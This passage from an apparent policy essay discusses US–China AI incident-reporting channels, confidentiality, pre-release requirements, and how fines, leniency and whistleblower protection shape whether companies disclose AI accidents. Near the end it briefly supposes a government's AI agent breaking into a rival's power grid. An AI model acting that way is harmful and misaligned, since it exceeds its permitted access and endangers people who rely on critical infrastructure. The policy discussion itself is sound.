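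Each government also has reasons to say little. Chow reports that former American officials defend the talks partly because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives China a reason to reveal as little as possible. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information, and Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

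Confidentiality would make governments more willing to report accidents, but it would also keep the public from learning about them. A government could promptly warn its rival and still hide the accident from its own voters. Such a warning might reduce the danger without creating pressure for new rules.

An agreement could also set requirements that developers must meet before they release a system. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that these should be the next subject. They could prevent some accidents, whereas a notification channel only limits the damage after an accident. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, however, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the two countries' relationship allows.

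### Making honest reports worthwhile

If governments react harshly to disclosed accidents, companies may learn to hide them. Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses for fear of automatic punishment or unwarranted shutdowns.

A calculation shows when this objection applies. Suppose a cover-up has a 30% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the company $100 million. Hiding the accident then costs $30 million on average, not counting any risk that the accident gets worse. If reporting it would cost $40 million in fines and lost business, a company that cares only about money will hide it.

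A government can change the company's choice by reducing the cost of an honest report to less than $30 million. It can also make exposure more likely through inspections or protection for whistleblowers. If the chance of exposure rises above 40%, hiding the incident becomes more expensive than reporting it. Raising the penalty for concealment also works, but less well if the company is confident that nobody will find out.

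Limited legal protection for timely reports is therefore a good answer to Laseter's objection. The law could reduce fines for companies that report a fault within a few days of discovering it, but still require them to repair it and compensate victims. American sentencing guidelines already offer companies something similar, as the Volkswagen case showed.

Chris Parker, Laseter's colleague, draws a comparison with product recalls. Manufacturers often discover defects that regulators can't see, so they need incentives to report them and credible penalties if they don't act. The comparison is limited because a carmaker can usually replace a faulty part, but an AI system may behave differently whenever its instructions or surroundings change. If the deadline for reporting an accident starts when the company discovers it, a careless company gains by not looking for accidents, so the law would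 also have to require monitoring.

States could agree not to treat a promptly reported accident as a hostile act, and to help contain it. A government whose AI agent had just broken into a rival's power grid would then have a strong reason to report the accident before the rival discovered it. Governments can't use fines to encourage each other to report accidents, and no court can protect them from the embarrassment of doing so.
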